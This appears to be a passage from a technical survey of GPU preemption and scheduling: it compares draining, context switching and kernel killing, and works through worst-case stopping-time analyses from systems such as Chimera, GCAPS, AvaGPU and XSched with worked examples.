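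The workload was ten of the eleven programs in Parboil, a benchmark suite that includes fluid simulation, medical imaging and matrix multiplication. The simulator couldn't model the eleventh, a graph search in which all blocks synchronise with one another. The ten programs have 24 kernels, which ran for 5 µs to 208 ms. Saving the state of one SM would take 2.75 to 16.2 µs, depending on the kernel, if the SM used only its own share of the memory bandwidth.

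Tanasic and colleagues ran between two and eight programs together and gave one of them priority. They compared its total running time with that on a GPU that takes kernels in order of arrival. Each range below shows how the average changed with the number of programs:

| Scheduler | Speed-up of the urgent program | Factor by which total throughput fell |
|---|---|---|
| Priority, but running kernels finish | Up to 1.6 | Baseline |
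| Priority with draining | 1.6 to 6 | 1.09 to 1.38 |
| Priority with full preemption | 2 to 15.6 | 1.08 to 1.12 |

Urgent programs with short kernels gained the most, because they had spent most of their time waiting for other programs' long kernels. With eight programs, full preemption made them run 63.7 times as fast, and draining made them run 16.2 times as fast. Programs with very long kernels never sped up by more than a factor of 1.76.

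Draining cost more throughput because SMs that held many blocks of different lengths ran partly empty until the last one was done.

In another test, the scheduler divided the SMs equally among the running kernels. Full preemption improved running time by an average factor of 1.5 to 2, compared with 1.4 to 1.65 for draining. With four or more programs, though, draining did better in roughly half of the mixes that improved at all. Tanasic and colleagues didn't count missed deadlines in either test.

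The study's figures for how long thread blocks last appear to be wrong. The matrix multiplication had 528 blocks and ran for 3,717 µs. Each SM could hold 14 of its blocks, so the 13 SMs could hold 182 and the kernel needed about three rounds. Tanasic and colleagues put the average block at 98.56 µs, but three rounds of that length would take only 0.3 ms. For practically every kernel, their block time equals

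kernel time × blocks per SM / total blocks,

which would be right for a GPU with a single SM. With 13 SMs, the blocks of most kernels must have lasted about 13 times as long, or roughly 1.2 ms for the matrix multiplication.

According to the published times, blocks in 18 of the 24 kernels took less time to run than an SM's state took to save, so draining should usually have been faster. With the corrected times, saving is faster for all but a few kernels, which fits the results for the urgent program better. It is unclear which block times the simulator used.

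### Choosing a technique for each block

*Chimera* (Park, Park and Mahlke, 2015) added a third technique, flushing, which kills a thread block and later reruns it from the start. Chimera estimates the overhead of all three techniques and chooses one for each block.

*论文笔记:Chimera* (2015), a set of reading notes that quotes the paper, explains how the costs change as a block runs. Suppose a block takes b in total and has already run for x, and saving its state takes s. Loading the state again later takes about as long as saving it. The costs are then roughly

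| Technique | Delay | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Flushing | Almost none | x |
| Saving | s | 2s |
| Draining | b − x | Little or none |

For example, suppose a block runs for 100 µs, its state takes 10 µs to save, and the SM must be free within 15 µs. During the block's last 15 µs, draining is fast enough and loses no work. During its first 20 µs, flushing loses less than the 20 µs needed to save and reload the state. In between, saving loses the least time of the techniques that meet the limit.

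Chimera has to predict b because it can't know in advance when a running block will end. It counts the instructions each block executes and converts the count into time using the number of cycles per instruction. This should work well if a kernel's blocks are alike. If one block does far more work than the others, Chimera may drain it because it seems nearly finished, and then wait much longer than predicted.

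Like other kills, flushing works only if a block gives the same result when it runs a second time. Park and colleagues relax this condition by considering how far each block has run. A block that overwrites its own input at the end isn't idempotent as a whole, but it can still restart safely if it hasn't reached the overwrite.

Chimera exceeded a 15 µs limit on 0.2% of requests to free SMs. The limit covered only clearing the SMs, not finishing the urgent work that followed. When several programs shared the GPU, average turnaround time improved by a factor of 5.5 and throughput by 12.2%. A 0.2% miss rate may be acceptable for a shared server, but a scheduler that relies on predicted block lengths can't guarantee a worst-case delay.

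*Enabling Fast Preemption via Dual-Kernel Support on GPUs* (Shieh, 2016) uses the same three techniques with a target limit of 2 µs. Chimera clears whole SMs, whereas Shieh's simulated GPU lets the urgent kernel move into part of an SM while some of the old blocks are still running there. Sharing the SM helps urgent work start sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the old kernel to leave the GPU completely. Shieh's scheme had a rate of deadline violations within 2% of an ideal scheme's, and it kept 2.93 times as much of the GPU's resources in use during preemption as an earlier technique. *PREMA* (2019) makes a similar three-way comparison for a neural-network accelerator.

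### What has changed since these studies

Full preemption now exists in real hardware. According to *Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling* (2025), modern NVIDIA and Intel GPUs save the state with a software routine much like the one Tanasic and colleagues simulated.

GPUs now hold much more state, but their memory bandwidth has grown at about the same rate. The K20c had about 4 MB of registers and shared memory, which would take at least 19 µs to save at the card's full memory bandwidth. An H100 has 16 times as much state and 16 times the bandwidth, so its minimum save time is almost the same.

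However, the A100's switch takes 0.2 ms, more than ten times as long as the longest save in the 2014 simulation. The simulations therefore underestimate how long full preemption takes, at least on NVIDIA's GPUs. With a 0.2 ms switch, draining would have been faster for 18 of the 24 Parboil kernels, even with the corrected block times.

The workloads have changed too. Most Parboil programs have little in common with a language model, although matrix multiplication is central to both. A modern model runs so many kernels in sequence that the work queued behind the running kernel matters more than it did in these simulations.

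In a more recent comparison, Hu and colleagues ran REEF in the A100 test in which Orion did badly. On NVIDIA's GPUs, REEF has to wait for the running kernel to finish. They set the latency target at the level that the Llama model met 99% of the time when it had the GPU to itself. With REEF, the share of requests that met the target was 1.5 times lower, or about 66%. Across all their tests, their own system, which drains split kernels, met its targets 3.5 times as often as REEF and had 2.4 times the background throughput. The two systems also fill idle time differently, so draining can't account for the whole difference.

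### A 61 ms matrix multiplication

No study has tested every mechanism on one modern AI kernel, but we can estimate the delays for a single example. Khodabandehlou and colleagues multiplied two 8192 × 8192 matrices on an A100 in 61 ms. Suppose this kernel belongs to a background job, nothing is queued behind it, and someone asks for the GPU at a random moment.

**Letting it finish** takes up to 61 ms and 30.5 ms on average. No work is lost.

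**Draining** depends on how the library divides the result into blocks. Assume that each block computes a tile of 128 by 128 numbers and that each of the A100's 108 SMs holds one block at a time. The result has

(8192 / 128)² = 4,096 tiles,

and 4,096 / 108 is just under 38, so the kernel runs in 38 rounds of

61 / 38 ≈ 1.6 ms.

Draining then takes at most 1.6 ms. If the blocks all start and end together, it takes 0.8 ms on average. If their starts have drifted apart, at least one block has usually just begun, so the drain takes nearly the full 1.6 ms.

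This figure depends on the tile size. With tiles of 256 by 128 numbers, there are half as many blocks and each lasts about 3.2 ms. Blocks would also take about twice as long if two shared each SM, since each would run at about half the speed.

**Full preemption** takes about 0.2 ms, or up to the measured maximum of 2.26 ms if the background job has just started a time slice. Tile size does not affect this delay.

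**Killing** the kernel would take less than 0.04 ms at REEF's speed or 22 ms at TReM's, and killing the whole process could take 3 seconds. None of these times was measured on an A100. A kill also discards 30.5 ms of work on average.

The lost time adds up if interruptions are frequent. At ten interruptions a second, full preemption would take about 5 ms of GPU time per second from the background job, assuming 0.5 ms for each interruption and return. If urgent requests killed the multiplication every 60 ms, it would never finish, because it needs 61 ms without interruption. A scheduler that kills kernels therefore needs a rule for when to let one finish.

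### Can an urgent request still meet its deadline?

Suppose the GPU is needed for a request that takes 5.3 ms and has to finish within 15 ms, like the ResNet-50 requests in the Berth tests. That leaves

15 − 5.3 = 9.7 ms

for clearing the GPU. If the request keeps the GPU once it has it, the longest waits above give these results:

| Mechanism | Longest wait | Request finishes after | Meets the deadline? |
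|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the kernel finish | 61 ms | 66.3 ms | No |
| Draining | 1.6 ms | 6.9 ms | Yes |
| Full preemption | 2.26 ms (longest measured) | 7.6 ms | Yes |
| Killing the kernel as in REEF | 0.04 ms | 5.3 ms | Yes |
| Killing the kernel as in TReM | 22 ms | 27.3 ms | No |
| Killing the process | 3,000 ms | 3,005 ms | No |

Letting the kernel finish meets the deadline if the request arrives when the multiplication has less than 9.7 ms left, which happens about 16% of the time. Draining would miss the deadline only if a block lasted longer than 9.7 ms, which would mean the whole kernel had about six rounds or fewer.

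TReM might also be fast enough in practice, because a service that is already running wouldn't need the 17 ms to start CUDA work in a new process. The request would then finish after 10.3 ms. But if the service has its own process, the time-slicer can interrupt the multiplication anyway, without discarding any work.

This comparison holds only if the request keeps the GPU until it finishes. Khodabandehlou and colleagues ran a smaller multiplication, which needs 8.5 ms of uninterrupted time, while another process ran the 61 ms kernels. With the default time slices, the two processes took turns and the smaller multiplication took 16 ms. Such a request would have missed a 15 ms deadline even though the GPU could switch to it within a fraction of a millisecond.

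Queued work can also lengthen the delay. If three more 61 ms multiplications are waiting behind the first and nothing stops them from starting, letting all four finish could take 244 ms. Draining only the first would free the SMs only briefly before the next one started. With full preemption, the background process would resume the same queue on its next turn.

### When the ranking changes

The multiplication takes 61 ms partly because it uses ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It needs about 1.1 trillion operations (2 × 8192³), and the A100 can perform at most 19.5 trillion of these per second. AI models usually use 16-bit numbers, for which the A100 has special circuits rated at 312 trillion operations per second. The same multiplication would then take at least 3.5 ms, and a request that waited for it to finish would be done after 8.8 ms, well before its deadline. If two more such kernels were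 queued ahead of it, the request would take 15.8 ms and be late.

The blocks would also be much shorter. If the multiplication still ran in 38 rounds, each block would last about 0.09 ms, so draining would be faster than a 0.2 ms switch. This is why draining compares well with switching in measurements of AI workloads but poorly in the 32-bit example. For much smaller blocks, such as those of a kernel that adds two arrays, a switch would take many times as long as a drain.

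It is best to let a nearly finished kernel complete. If the 61 ms multiplication has 0.1 ms left, waiting takes half as long as a 0.2 ms switch and adds no overhead, while killing the kernel would discard 60.9 ms of work. Draining gives the same result as waiting, because all the remaining blocks have already started. A request has only about a 0.3% chance of arriving in the last 0.2 ms of a kernel this long, compared with a two in three chance for a 0.3 ms kernel.

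A scheduler often doesn't know how much time a kernel has left. It could wait for 0.2 ms and interrupt the kernel only if it is still running. The delay would then usually be no more than 0.4 ms, twice the time a switch takes, and the scheduler would avoid interrupting kernels that were about to end. This works only if the scheduler can choose when to interrupt, which ordinary CUDA doesn't allow.

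A persistent kernel changes the ranking most, because waiting and draining then have no time limit. Full preemption still takes about 0.2 ms and pauses the kernel only until its next turn. A kill ends the kernel permanently and could lose hours of unsaved work.

An operator who wants to end a job and doesn't need its results can disregard lost work and judge a kill by its delay and the access it requires. That operator can accept a 3-second delay, which a 15 ms deadline would rule out.

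### The mechanisms side by side

The delays in the following table come from different GPUs and shouldn't be read as limits. For full preemption, *GCAPS* (2024) cites earlier work that found switching times of 50 to 750 µs, and the A100's 0.2 ms lies within this range. The "no bound" column lists cases where the delay could last indefinitely. Even outside those cases, NVIDIA doesn't guarantee a maximum for any of these mechanisms.

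| Mechanism | What sets the delay | Typical delay | When it has no bound | What is lost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting the kernel finish | Time left in the running kernel, plus any queue that can't be held back | A few µs to tens of ms per kernel | The kernel is persistent or stuck in a loop, or new work keeps joining the queue | Nothing | A launch gate to limit the queue |
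| Draining | The running block that finishes last | Usually under 0.4 ms for AI kernels; up to 1.6 ms in the 32-bit example | A block never ends or never checks the flag | No work, but some SMs are idle while others finish | Control over launches and a version of the kernel that software can split or rewrite |
| Full preemption | Time to halt the threads and save their state, plus any wait for a time slice to end | 0.05 to 0.75 ms, plus up to about 2 ms for the slice at the default setting | The GPU or driver stops responding | No work, but about 0.5 ms of GPU time per interruption on an A100 | A separate process; a modified driver for more control over when it happens |
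| Killing the kernel | Time to clear the queue and end the blocks | Under 0.04 ms with REEF on an AMD GPU; 5 ms with TReM on an old NVIDIA GPU | The GPU or driver stops responding | The kernel's unfinished work with REEF; the whole task with TReM | A modified driver and recompiled kernels for REEF; a wrapper around each launch for TReM |
| Killing the process | Time for the operating system and driver to clean up | 3 s on an old NVIDIA GPU | The process is in an uninterruptible wait, or the GPU or driver stops responding | All work since the last checkpoint, and the weights in GPU memory | Permission to kill the process |

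## Can a worst-case stopping time be proved?

Self-driving cars, drones and robots use GPUs for work that has to finish on time. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 100 ms, so detecting a pedestrian 100 ms late may be as dangerous as a wrong detection. *RTGPU* (Gheibi-Fetrat, Ahmadi-Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025), a survey of GPUs in time-critical systems, distinguishes hard, firm and soft deadlines. Missing a hard deadline can be catastrophic, as in flight control. A result that misses a firm deadline is worthless, but the system carries on. A soft deadline, as in video streaming, allows some lateness.

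To check that tasks will meet hard deadlines, engineers calculate the latest time each task could finish and compare it with the task's deadline. This is called response-time analysis, and it needs a limit on how long lower-priority work can delay the task.

### From a blocking delay to a deadline

Suppose several tasks repeat at regular intervals and have fixed priorities. For a given task, let C be the most GPU time it needs and B the longest time that lower-priority work can block it. Each higher-priority task h needs at most Cₕ and starts at most once every Tₕ. The worst-case response time R is then the smallest solution of

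R = C + B + Σ ⌈R / Tₕ⌉ × Cₕ,

where the sum covers all higher-priority tasks and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The rounded term counts how often task h can start before the given task has finished. Because R is on both sides, engineers start with C + B, put it into the right-hand side and repeat until the answer stops changing.

For example, a camera task needs 10 ms of GPU time every 50 ms, and a mapping task with lower priority needs 20 ms every 100 ms. Each task has to finish one run before its next run starts. Both run short kernels, so the camera task can overtake the mapping task almost immediately. A background job on the same GPU runs the 61 ms matrix multiplication.

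If the multiplication has to finish, B is 61 ms. The camera task then takes up to 10 + 61 = 71 ms and misses its deadline. For the mapping task, the first estimate of R is 20 + 61 = 81 ms. The camera task can start twice in that time, which raises R to 101 ms. It can start three times in 101 ms, which raises R to 111 ms. It can't start a fourth time within 111 ms, so R stays at 111 ms and the mapping task also misses its deadline.

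If the GPU can interrupt the multiplication within 1 ms, the camera task takes at most 11 ms and the mapping task at most 20 + 1 + 10 = 31 ms. Both would still pass if B were 40 ms. The proof therefore works even with a fairly long blocking delay, as long as the delay never exceeds B. It also counts B only once, which assumes that the background job can't run again between two of the camera task's kernels.

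An order to stop a job can be treated as a top-priority task that needs almost no GPU time. Its execution time C is negligible, and the sum is zero because no higher-priority task can delay it. The response time is then R = B, which is the blocking delay D.

### GCAPS: priorities in the driver

*GCAPS*, by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, limits B by changing the driver on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and vehicles. Programmers mark the start and end of each stretch of GPU work, called a GPU segment, with a one-line call to the driver. When a segment starts, the driver

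1. compares the task's priority with that of the task on the GPU;
2. if the new task has higher priority, builds a runlist that contains only that task's time-slice groups;
3. gives the runlist to the GPU and waits until the GPU has accepted it.

The GPU then switches to the new task. At the end of the segment, the driver resumes the waiting real-time task with the highest priority. If no real-time task is waiting, it resumes all the ordinary tasks, which share the GPU by time-slicing.

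GCAPS keeps an interrupted task off the GPU until the driver puts it back on the runlist, a lasting pause that ordinary time-slicing doesn't provide. The task's memory and queued work stay in place. Implementing GCAPS took about 300 lines of driver code.

*Unleashing the Power of Preemptive Priority-based Scheduling for Real-Time GPU Tasks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of GCAPS, also presents a version that needs no changes to programs. A thread in the operating system checks every millisecond whether any task has started or stopped, and if one has, it updates the runlist. But this version reserves the GPU for a task even while that task is computing on the CPU. Tasks also have to keep a CPU core busy while they wait for the GPU, because the thread would treat a sleeping task as one that had stopped.

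In the GCAPS analysis, ε is the longest time for one runlist update, including the call to the driver and the context switch. Each segment needs two updates, one to put the task on the runlist and one to take it off, so it costs 2ε. The driver makes one update at a time, so a task may also have to wait ε for a lower-priority task's update before each segment, and once more at the start of the job. For a job with n segments, the total is

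2nε + (n + 1)ε = (3n + 1)ε.

With ε = 1 ms, one segment can add as much as 4 ms. Marking each of a model's thousand kernels as a separate segment could add as much as three seconds, so it is better to put a whole inference into one segment.

The remaining lemmas limit the delays from other tasks:

- A higher-priority task adds its GPU time plus 2ε per segment each time it can start. If it runs on another CPU core, its GPU work may start late and fall into the period under study, so the count becomes ⌈(R + J) / Tₕ⌉, where J is the longest such lateness.
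- A higher-priority task on the same CPU core also adds its CPU time.
- If that task keeps the core busy while waiting for the GPU, anything that delays its GPU work also delays the other tasks on the core. If it sleeps instead, this delay is zero.
- Real-time tasks never take turns on the GPU, so time-slicing adds nothing.

The last lemma depends on the driver removing every other task from the runlist. In the published pseudocode, a newly arrived real-time task displaces only one task. If two ordinary tasks were sharing the GPU, a literal implementation would leave one of them on the runlist to take turns with the real-time task. It is clear from the paper's text that the real-time task is meant to have the GPU alone, so the mistake may be only in the pseudocode. Anyone relying on the proof would still have to check the released code.

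The analysis also implies a limit for a stop, which *GCAPS* doesn't calculate. Suppose a top-priority control task starts a GPU segment in order to push another job off the GPU. It may wait ε twice for other tasks' updates and ε for its own, so

D ≤ 3ε,

however long the interrupted kernel would have run. The job then stays off the GPU until the control task ends its segment.

### What the Jetson boards measured

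The Riverside researchers ran seven programs on a Jetson Xavier NX for 30 seconds. Five were real-time tasks, and the others were an ordinary matrix multiplication and a graphics program. The table gives the longest observed response times and the calculated bounds for the version in which tasks sleep while they wait for the GPU:

| Task | Its own CPU and GPU work | Default driver: longest seen | Default driver: bound | GCAPS: longest seen | GCAPS: bound |
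|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 ms | 45.3 ms | 60 ms | 10.2 ms | 16 ms |
| 2 | 14 ms | 67.0 ms | 73.6 ms | 22.4 ms | 32 ms |
| 3 (CPU only) | 67 ms | 71.8 ms | 76 ms | 67.4 ms | 75 ms |
| 4 | 27 ms | 86.5 ms | 98.2 ms | 43.2 ms | 59 ms |
| 5 | 18 ms | 86.6 ms | 127.8 ms | 49.2 ms | 79 ms |

Every observation was below its bound. With ε = 1 ms, the formula gives 11 + 4 = 15 ms for task 1, close to the published 16 ms.

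On the Xavier NX, runlist updates took 421 µs on average and 1,021 µs at most. On a Jetson Orin Nano, which has a slower GPU clock, they took 783 µs on average and 1,149 µs at most. If these maxima were true limits, a stop would take at most 3.1 ms on the Xavier NX and 3.4 ms on the Orin Nano.

*GCAPS* also tested the analysis on randomly generated task sets, 1,000 for each setting, and found that up to 40% more sets passed than with earlier methods. These calculations assumed an ε of 1 ms, which both boards had exceeded by up to 15%. The ranking probably still holds, because the excess was small and the comparison assumed little or no switching overhead for the rival methods. But a proof that used ε = 1 ms would have relied on a false assumption for either board.

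Some task sets passed only when a task's GPU work had a different priority from its CPU work. In one example, a task that needed the GPU for 10 ms missed its deadline because another task's 80 ms segment went first. It met the deadline once its GPU work had the higher priority. Tasks on the same CPU core must keep the same priority order for both kinds of work, or they might deadlock.

When tasks used the GPU only briefly, GCAPS did worse than FMLP+, a method that never interrupts GPU work, because the updates took more time than the interruptions saved.

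### A deadline scheduler in the hypervisor

*Deadline-based Scheduling for GPU with Preemption Support* (Capodieci, Cavicchioli and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheduler for NVIDIA's Drive PX, a computer for self-driving cars. One of the four authors worked at NVIDIA, and the team could modify the company's hypervisor, the software that runs several operating systems on one machine. The scheduler gives the GPU a runlist with only one application at a time, plus any programs the application depends on.

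The scheduler uses earliest deadline first instead of fixed priorities, so it always runs the job whose deadline is nearest. On a single processor with no switching costs, this meets every deadline as long as the tasks need no more than 100% of the processor's time and each task's deadline equals its period. The scheduler also gives each task a budget equal to its longest expected running time. If a task exceeds its budget, the scheduler postpones that task's deadline so that others can interrupt it. A wrong estimate therefore mainly delays the task it was made for. Under fixed priorities without budgets, an urgent task that ran too long would delay all lower-priority tasks.

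Capodieci and colleagues tested the scheduler with a small image-recognition network, a graphics program that had to draw 30 frames per second, and two ordinary graphics programs that overloaded the GPU. The network needed up to 3 ms and had a deadline of 4 ms, which left 1 ms for all delays. Under NVIDIA's scheduler, 5.6% of the real-time jobs were late, even though they had the highest of its three priority levels. With the new scheduler, none were late, and the network's longest response time fell by 93%.

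A confidentiality agreement with NVIDIA prevented Capodieci and colleagues from publishing their code or detailed overhead measurements. They estimate that saving a kernel's state takes about 50 µs, since the GPU has only two SMs and about 1 MB to save. For graphics work they use a limit of 750 µs, half the time the board's guide gives for resetting a stuck program's channel. *GCAPS* cites these two figures as the range of switching times, but neither is a measurement of a switch between compute kernels.

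### A bound for ordinary time-slicing

Both papers also derive bounds for NVIDIA's default scheduler. Suppose a task needs the GPU for G, each slice lasts L, a switch takes θ, and ν other processes always have work. The task needs ⌈G / L⌉ slices and may have to wait for all the other processes before each one. *GCAPS* therefore limits the extra delay to

⌈G / L⌉ × ν × (L + θ).

With G = 10 ms, L = 1 ms, θ = 0.2 ms and four other processes, this is 10 × 4 × 1.2 = 48 ms.

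The formula seems to leave out one switch per round. Going through four other processes and back takes five switches, so the limit should be

10 × (4 × 1 + 5 × 0.2) = 50 ms.

The corresponding formula by Capodieci and colleagues counts only one switch per round and gives 42 ms. The differences are small here, but a task delayed by an extra 49 ms would exceed both published bounds even if the GPU were working correctly.

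This bound also requires a limit on the number of processes. In the example, each additional process adds 12 ms, so on a shared server, any user who can start more processes can push the delay past the calculated bound.

### Proofs without interruption

A bound can also be proved without interrupting GPU work. FMLP+ and a similar method, MPCP, treat the GPU as a lock that one task holds at a time. Other tasks must wait for the holder to finish, so B depends on the longest GPU segment of any lower-priority task. *GCAPS* gives an example in which the most urgent task takes 6.75 units of time with a lock and 3.5 units plus 2ε with interruption.

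According to Gheibi-Fetrat and colleagues, running tasks to completion makes their timing more predictable and avoids switching overhead. Other schedulers in their survey also assign tasks fixed time slots or divide the GPU's SMs among them. Only one of the 18 non-preemptive schedulers they list is for hard deadlines.

A lock can be enough if every segment is short. In the camera example, any bound on B up to 40 ms would be enough. But a lock gives no bound for a persistent kernel.

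A system that fails a test may still meet every deadline. The FMLP+ analysis couldn't guarantee that task 1 would meet its deadline on the Xavier NX, although no task was late during the run. Such an analysis assumes that every delay is as long as possible and comes at the worst moment, a combination that may be extremely rare or even impossible.

### What the proofs assume

The GCAPS paper obtained C and G by timing each program and rounding up. A language model's running time also depends on the length of the prompt and the number of requests it serves together, so a proof would need enforced limits on both, unless the model is stopped by full preemption.

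*GCAPS* states that NVIDIA's GPUs interrupt compute work only between thread blocks, and it includes the longest block in θ. Capodieci and colleagues, including a co-author from NVIDIA, write that GPUs since Pascal can interrupt compute work between instructions. If *GCAPS* were right, a block in an endless loop would make θ infinite. On the Drive PX, each channel has a setting that allows interruption between instructions, only between blocks, or not at all. A proof therefore has to establish which setting every job uses. NVIDIA could also change the default in a new driver. Bakita and Anderson have already found published proofs that relied on false assumptions about the hardware.

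On Jetson and Drive PX boards, the CPU and GPU share memory. Saving 1 MB takes 50 µs at 20 GB per second, but 200 µs if other memory traffic leaves only 5 GB per second. Kernels also run more slowly when they wait for data. Capodieci and colleagues left this problem to future work. A measured ε reflects only the traffic present during the test, and traffic could be heavier later.

A proof of a worst-case stopping time has to assume that the GPU responds to the driver. When GCAPS submits a new runlist, the driver repeatedly checks the GPU until the update is finished. If the GPU never replies, that wait has no limit, and other tasks that need an update have to wait too. Capodieci and colleagues' simulations exclude stuck programs that need a reset. Failed GPU resets show that these cases happen in practice, and they may be when an operator most needs to stop a job.

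### If the ordinary operating system is compromised

GCAPS depends on the operating system's driver to enforce priorities, so its bound no longer holds if an attacker controls the operating system. The Drive PX scheduler runs in the hypervisor, outside the operating systems that run the applications, but then the hypervisor has to be trustworthy.

*Secure and Timely GPU Execution in Cyber-physical Systems* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2023) presents AvaGPU, which is meant to keep safety-critical GPU work on time even if an attacker controls the ordinary operating system. AvaGPU uses TrustZone, an Arm processor feature that separates a small trusted system from the ordinary one. The trusted system checks changes to the GPU's settings and memory mappings and decides which task may run. A compiler adds code that makes GPU tasks save their state and exit on request. AvaGPU accepts only signed GPU programs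 and kills any task that doesn't yield.

To notice the problem in time, AvaGPU checks the progress of the critical task at several points. Let e be the task's normal running time, g the longest gap between checks, n the number of checks, c the time each check takes and d the deadline. The checks are frequent enough if

e + g + n × c ≤ d.

Suppose a task takes 30 ms, has a deadline of 50 ms and loses 0.1 ms to each check. With a single check at the end, the delay could go undetected for 30 ms, and the task would finish after 60.1 ms. Adding a check halfway through shortens the gap between checks to 15 ms, and the task finishes after 45.2 ms. The inequality omits the time needed to kill the unresponsive task, which would have to fit in the remaining 4.8 ms.

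On a Jetson AGX Orin, an object detector from a self-driving program took 48 ms on average. Hostile GPU work increased this to 339 ms, past the 250 ms deadline, and AvaGPU reduced it to 57 ms. Across GPU benchmarks, AvaGPU slowed programs in the ordinary system by 15.87% on average.

In tests with artificial tasks, deadlines held until the legitimate tasks needed more than 69% of the available time. This matches a classic result for fixed priorities in which tasks with shorter periods go first. If k tasks have deadlines equal to their periods and nothing blocks them, they always meet their deadlines when their total share of the processor is at most

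k × (2^(1/k) − 1),

which approaches ln 2, or about 69%, as k grows.

The guarantee still depends on the processor, the GPU, their firmware, a secure timer and the special compiler. Wang and colleagues also assume that the maximum running times of critical tasks are known and that the trusted software has no vulnerabilities. Keeping that software small makes the second assumption more plausible. AvaGPU adds 7,301 lines of trusted code, while NVIDIA's full driver for the board has about 46,000.

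### Why a measured maximum is not a bound

Some of the values in these proofs, including ε, come from tests. Suppose a tester sends n independent stop requests and none takes longer than a chosen limit. If the true share of overruns is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that the test can't exclude with 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

so for large n,

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

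For tests about the size of the A100 tiny-kernel tests, this gives 1.5% with 200 requests and almost 0.9% with 350. To exclude a rate above one in a million, a tester would need three million requests without an overrun, which would take 33 hours at one request every 40 ms. Excluding a rate above one in a billion would take almost four years at the same pace.

The GCAPS run was smaller still. Task 5 started every 400 ms, or 75 times in 30 seconds, so even if it never overran, its true overrun rate could be as high as 4%. These starts weren't independent either. The real-time tasks began together and had periods of 100 to 400 ms, so their pattern of starts repeated every 1.2 seconds, or 25 times in the run. Any variation between repeats came from other sources, such as the graphics program.

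A longer test doesn't help if conditions stay the same. Averaging can also hide the worst case. To measure θ, *GCAPS* ran several identical kernels together, subtracted the time they would need one after another from the total time, and divided the difference by the number of slices. The average switching time was more than 200 µs on both boards, but one very slow switch among hundreds of normal ones would hardly change the average.

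To look for the worst case, a tester would have to vary at least

- the running work, including kernels with long blocks, kernels that fill the registers and shared memory, and endless loops;
- the moment of the request, especially just after a time slice or another runlist update has begun;
- the amount of queued work and the number of processes;
- memory traffic from the CPU, data copies and other GPU work;
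- CPU load, and driver activity such as starting processes or allocating memory;
- the GPU's clock speed and temperature;
- the GPU model, the individual board, and the driver and firmware versions.

Some overruns may occur only when two conditions coincide. If the conditions are independent and each occurs in one request out of a thousand, random testing will trigger the overrun about once in a million requests. Creating both conditions deliberately makes more sense, but testers can combine only the conditions they know about, and NVIDIA's undocumented scheduling rules may depend on others.

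A large margin can compensate for some of this uncertainty. Task 1 on the Xavier NX needs 11 ms of its own time and has a deadline of 100 ms. Since a runlist update can delay it by up to 4ε in total, it meets the deadline as long as

ε ≤ (100 − 11) / 4 ≈ 22 ms,

which is more than 20 times the longest update observed. An engineer could use a limit of 10 ms for ε with much more confidence than 1 ms. No margin is large enough for a GPU that never replies, so the driver would also need a time limit for its own wait and another way to stop the work when that limit expires.

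## How do AMD, Intel and neural-network accelerators interrupt work?

The Linux drivers for Intel's and AMD's GPUs limit how long they wait for work to yield, and trigger a reset if it doesn't yield in time. Many neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips or parts of chips that only run neural networks, run jobs in order of arrival without interrupting them. *XSched* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler that works on GPUs, NPUs and other accelerators, and groups devices by how much of a job the host can stop.

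### Three levels of control over a queue

Accelerators generally take commands from a queue. A command may be a GPU kernel, a memory copy or, on an NPU, an operation such as one layer of a model. XSched puts its own queue, the XQueue, in front of the device's queue. A program submits commands to the XQueue and waits for them as usual, while a separate scheduler can suspend and resume the XQueue. Programs need no changes because a library in each process intercepts the calls to the driver.

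What happens when the scheduler suspends an XQueue depends on the device:

- *Level 1* holds back commands that XSched has not yet sent to the device. This is a launch gate. It needs only a way to send a command and to learn when it has finished, which every accelerator provides.
- *Level 2* also keeps commands that are already in the device's queue from starting.
- *Level 3* also interrupts the command that is running.

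If at most N commands are on the device and the longest takes T, the delay is roughly

- Level 1: D ≤ N × T
- Level 2: D ≤ T

At Level 3, the delay doesn't depend on T.

With N = 1, Level 1 would be as fast as Level 2, but the device would sit idle between commands. When Shen and colleagues tried this, the overhead was between 8% and 151%, depending on the device. XSched therefore allows between 2 and 16 commands on the device at once. When it reaches the limit, it waits for half of them to finish before sending more. This reduced the overhead to at most 3.4%.

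Level 2 works differently on different chips. On Intel's NPU3720, a small processor on the chip stops taking commands from the queue. Intel added this ability in a firmware update seven months after releasing the chip, and Shen and colleagues had to modify the driver to use it. On NVIDIA GPUs, XSched uses a flag to discard queued kernels, as REEF does on AMD GPUs. XSched inserts the flag check into the compiled machine code, so it also works with closed libraries such as cuBLAS. Tally and Hummingbird have to replace those libraries' kernels.

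For Level 3, XSched can set a process's time slice to zero on NVIDIA's GPUs. It can also use an undocumented driver call, intended for debugging, that halts every running kernel. A routine on the GPU then aborts the chosen kernel and lets the others continue. Because this second method kills the kernel, XSched uses it only on idempotent kernels, which Shen and colleagues identified by hand.

They measured the delay on three devices with commands of 0.5 ms each and a limit of eight on the device. In another test on all ten devices, an urgent job shared each device with an identical background job. Under the devices' own schedulers, this raised the urgent job's 99th-percentile latency by 60% to 119%. The last column shows the increase with XSched:

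| Highest level used | Devices | 99th-percentile delay at this level | Increase in urgent job's latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMD MI50 and Intel Arc GPUs; Ascend 910b and NVIDIA DLA NPUs; NVIDIA's PVA and OFA vision chips; a Xilinx programmable chip | About 4 ms | 7.3% to 29.6% |
| 2 | NVIDIA K40m GPU; Intel NPU3720 | About 0.5 ms | 3.8% and 5.4% |
| 3 | NVIDIA GV100 GPU | 0.032 ms | 1.9% |

The 4 ms figure comes from running the K40m, NPU3720 and GV100 at Level 1. The 0.032 ms figure is probably the time to abort a kernel, because switching time slices took about 0.2 ms on the A100 in the Berth tests.

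The levels describe what Shen and colleagues built, and some of the hardware can do more. For example, the table lists the MI50 at Level 1, but REEF kills running kernels on that GPU.

Commands also tend to run longer on NPUs. In the image model ResNet-152, they took 2 to 113 µs on the GV100 and 95 to 661 µs on NVIDIA's DLA. With eight commands on the device, a Level 1 stop could take up to 0.9 ms on the GV100 and 5.3 ms on the DLA.

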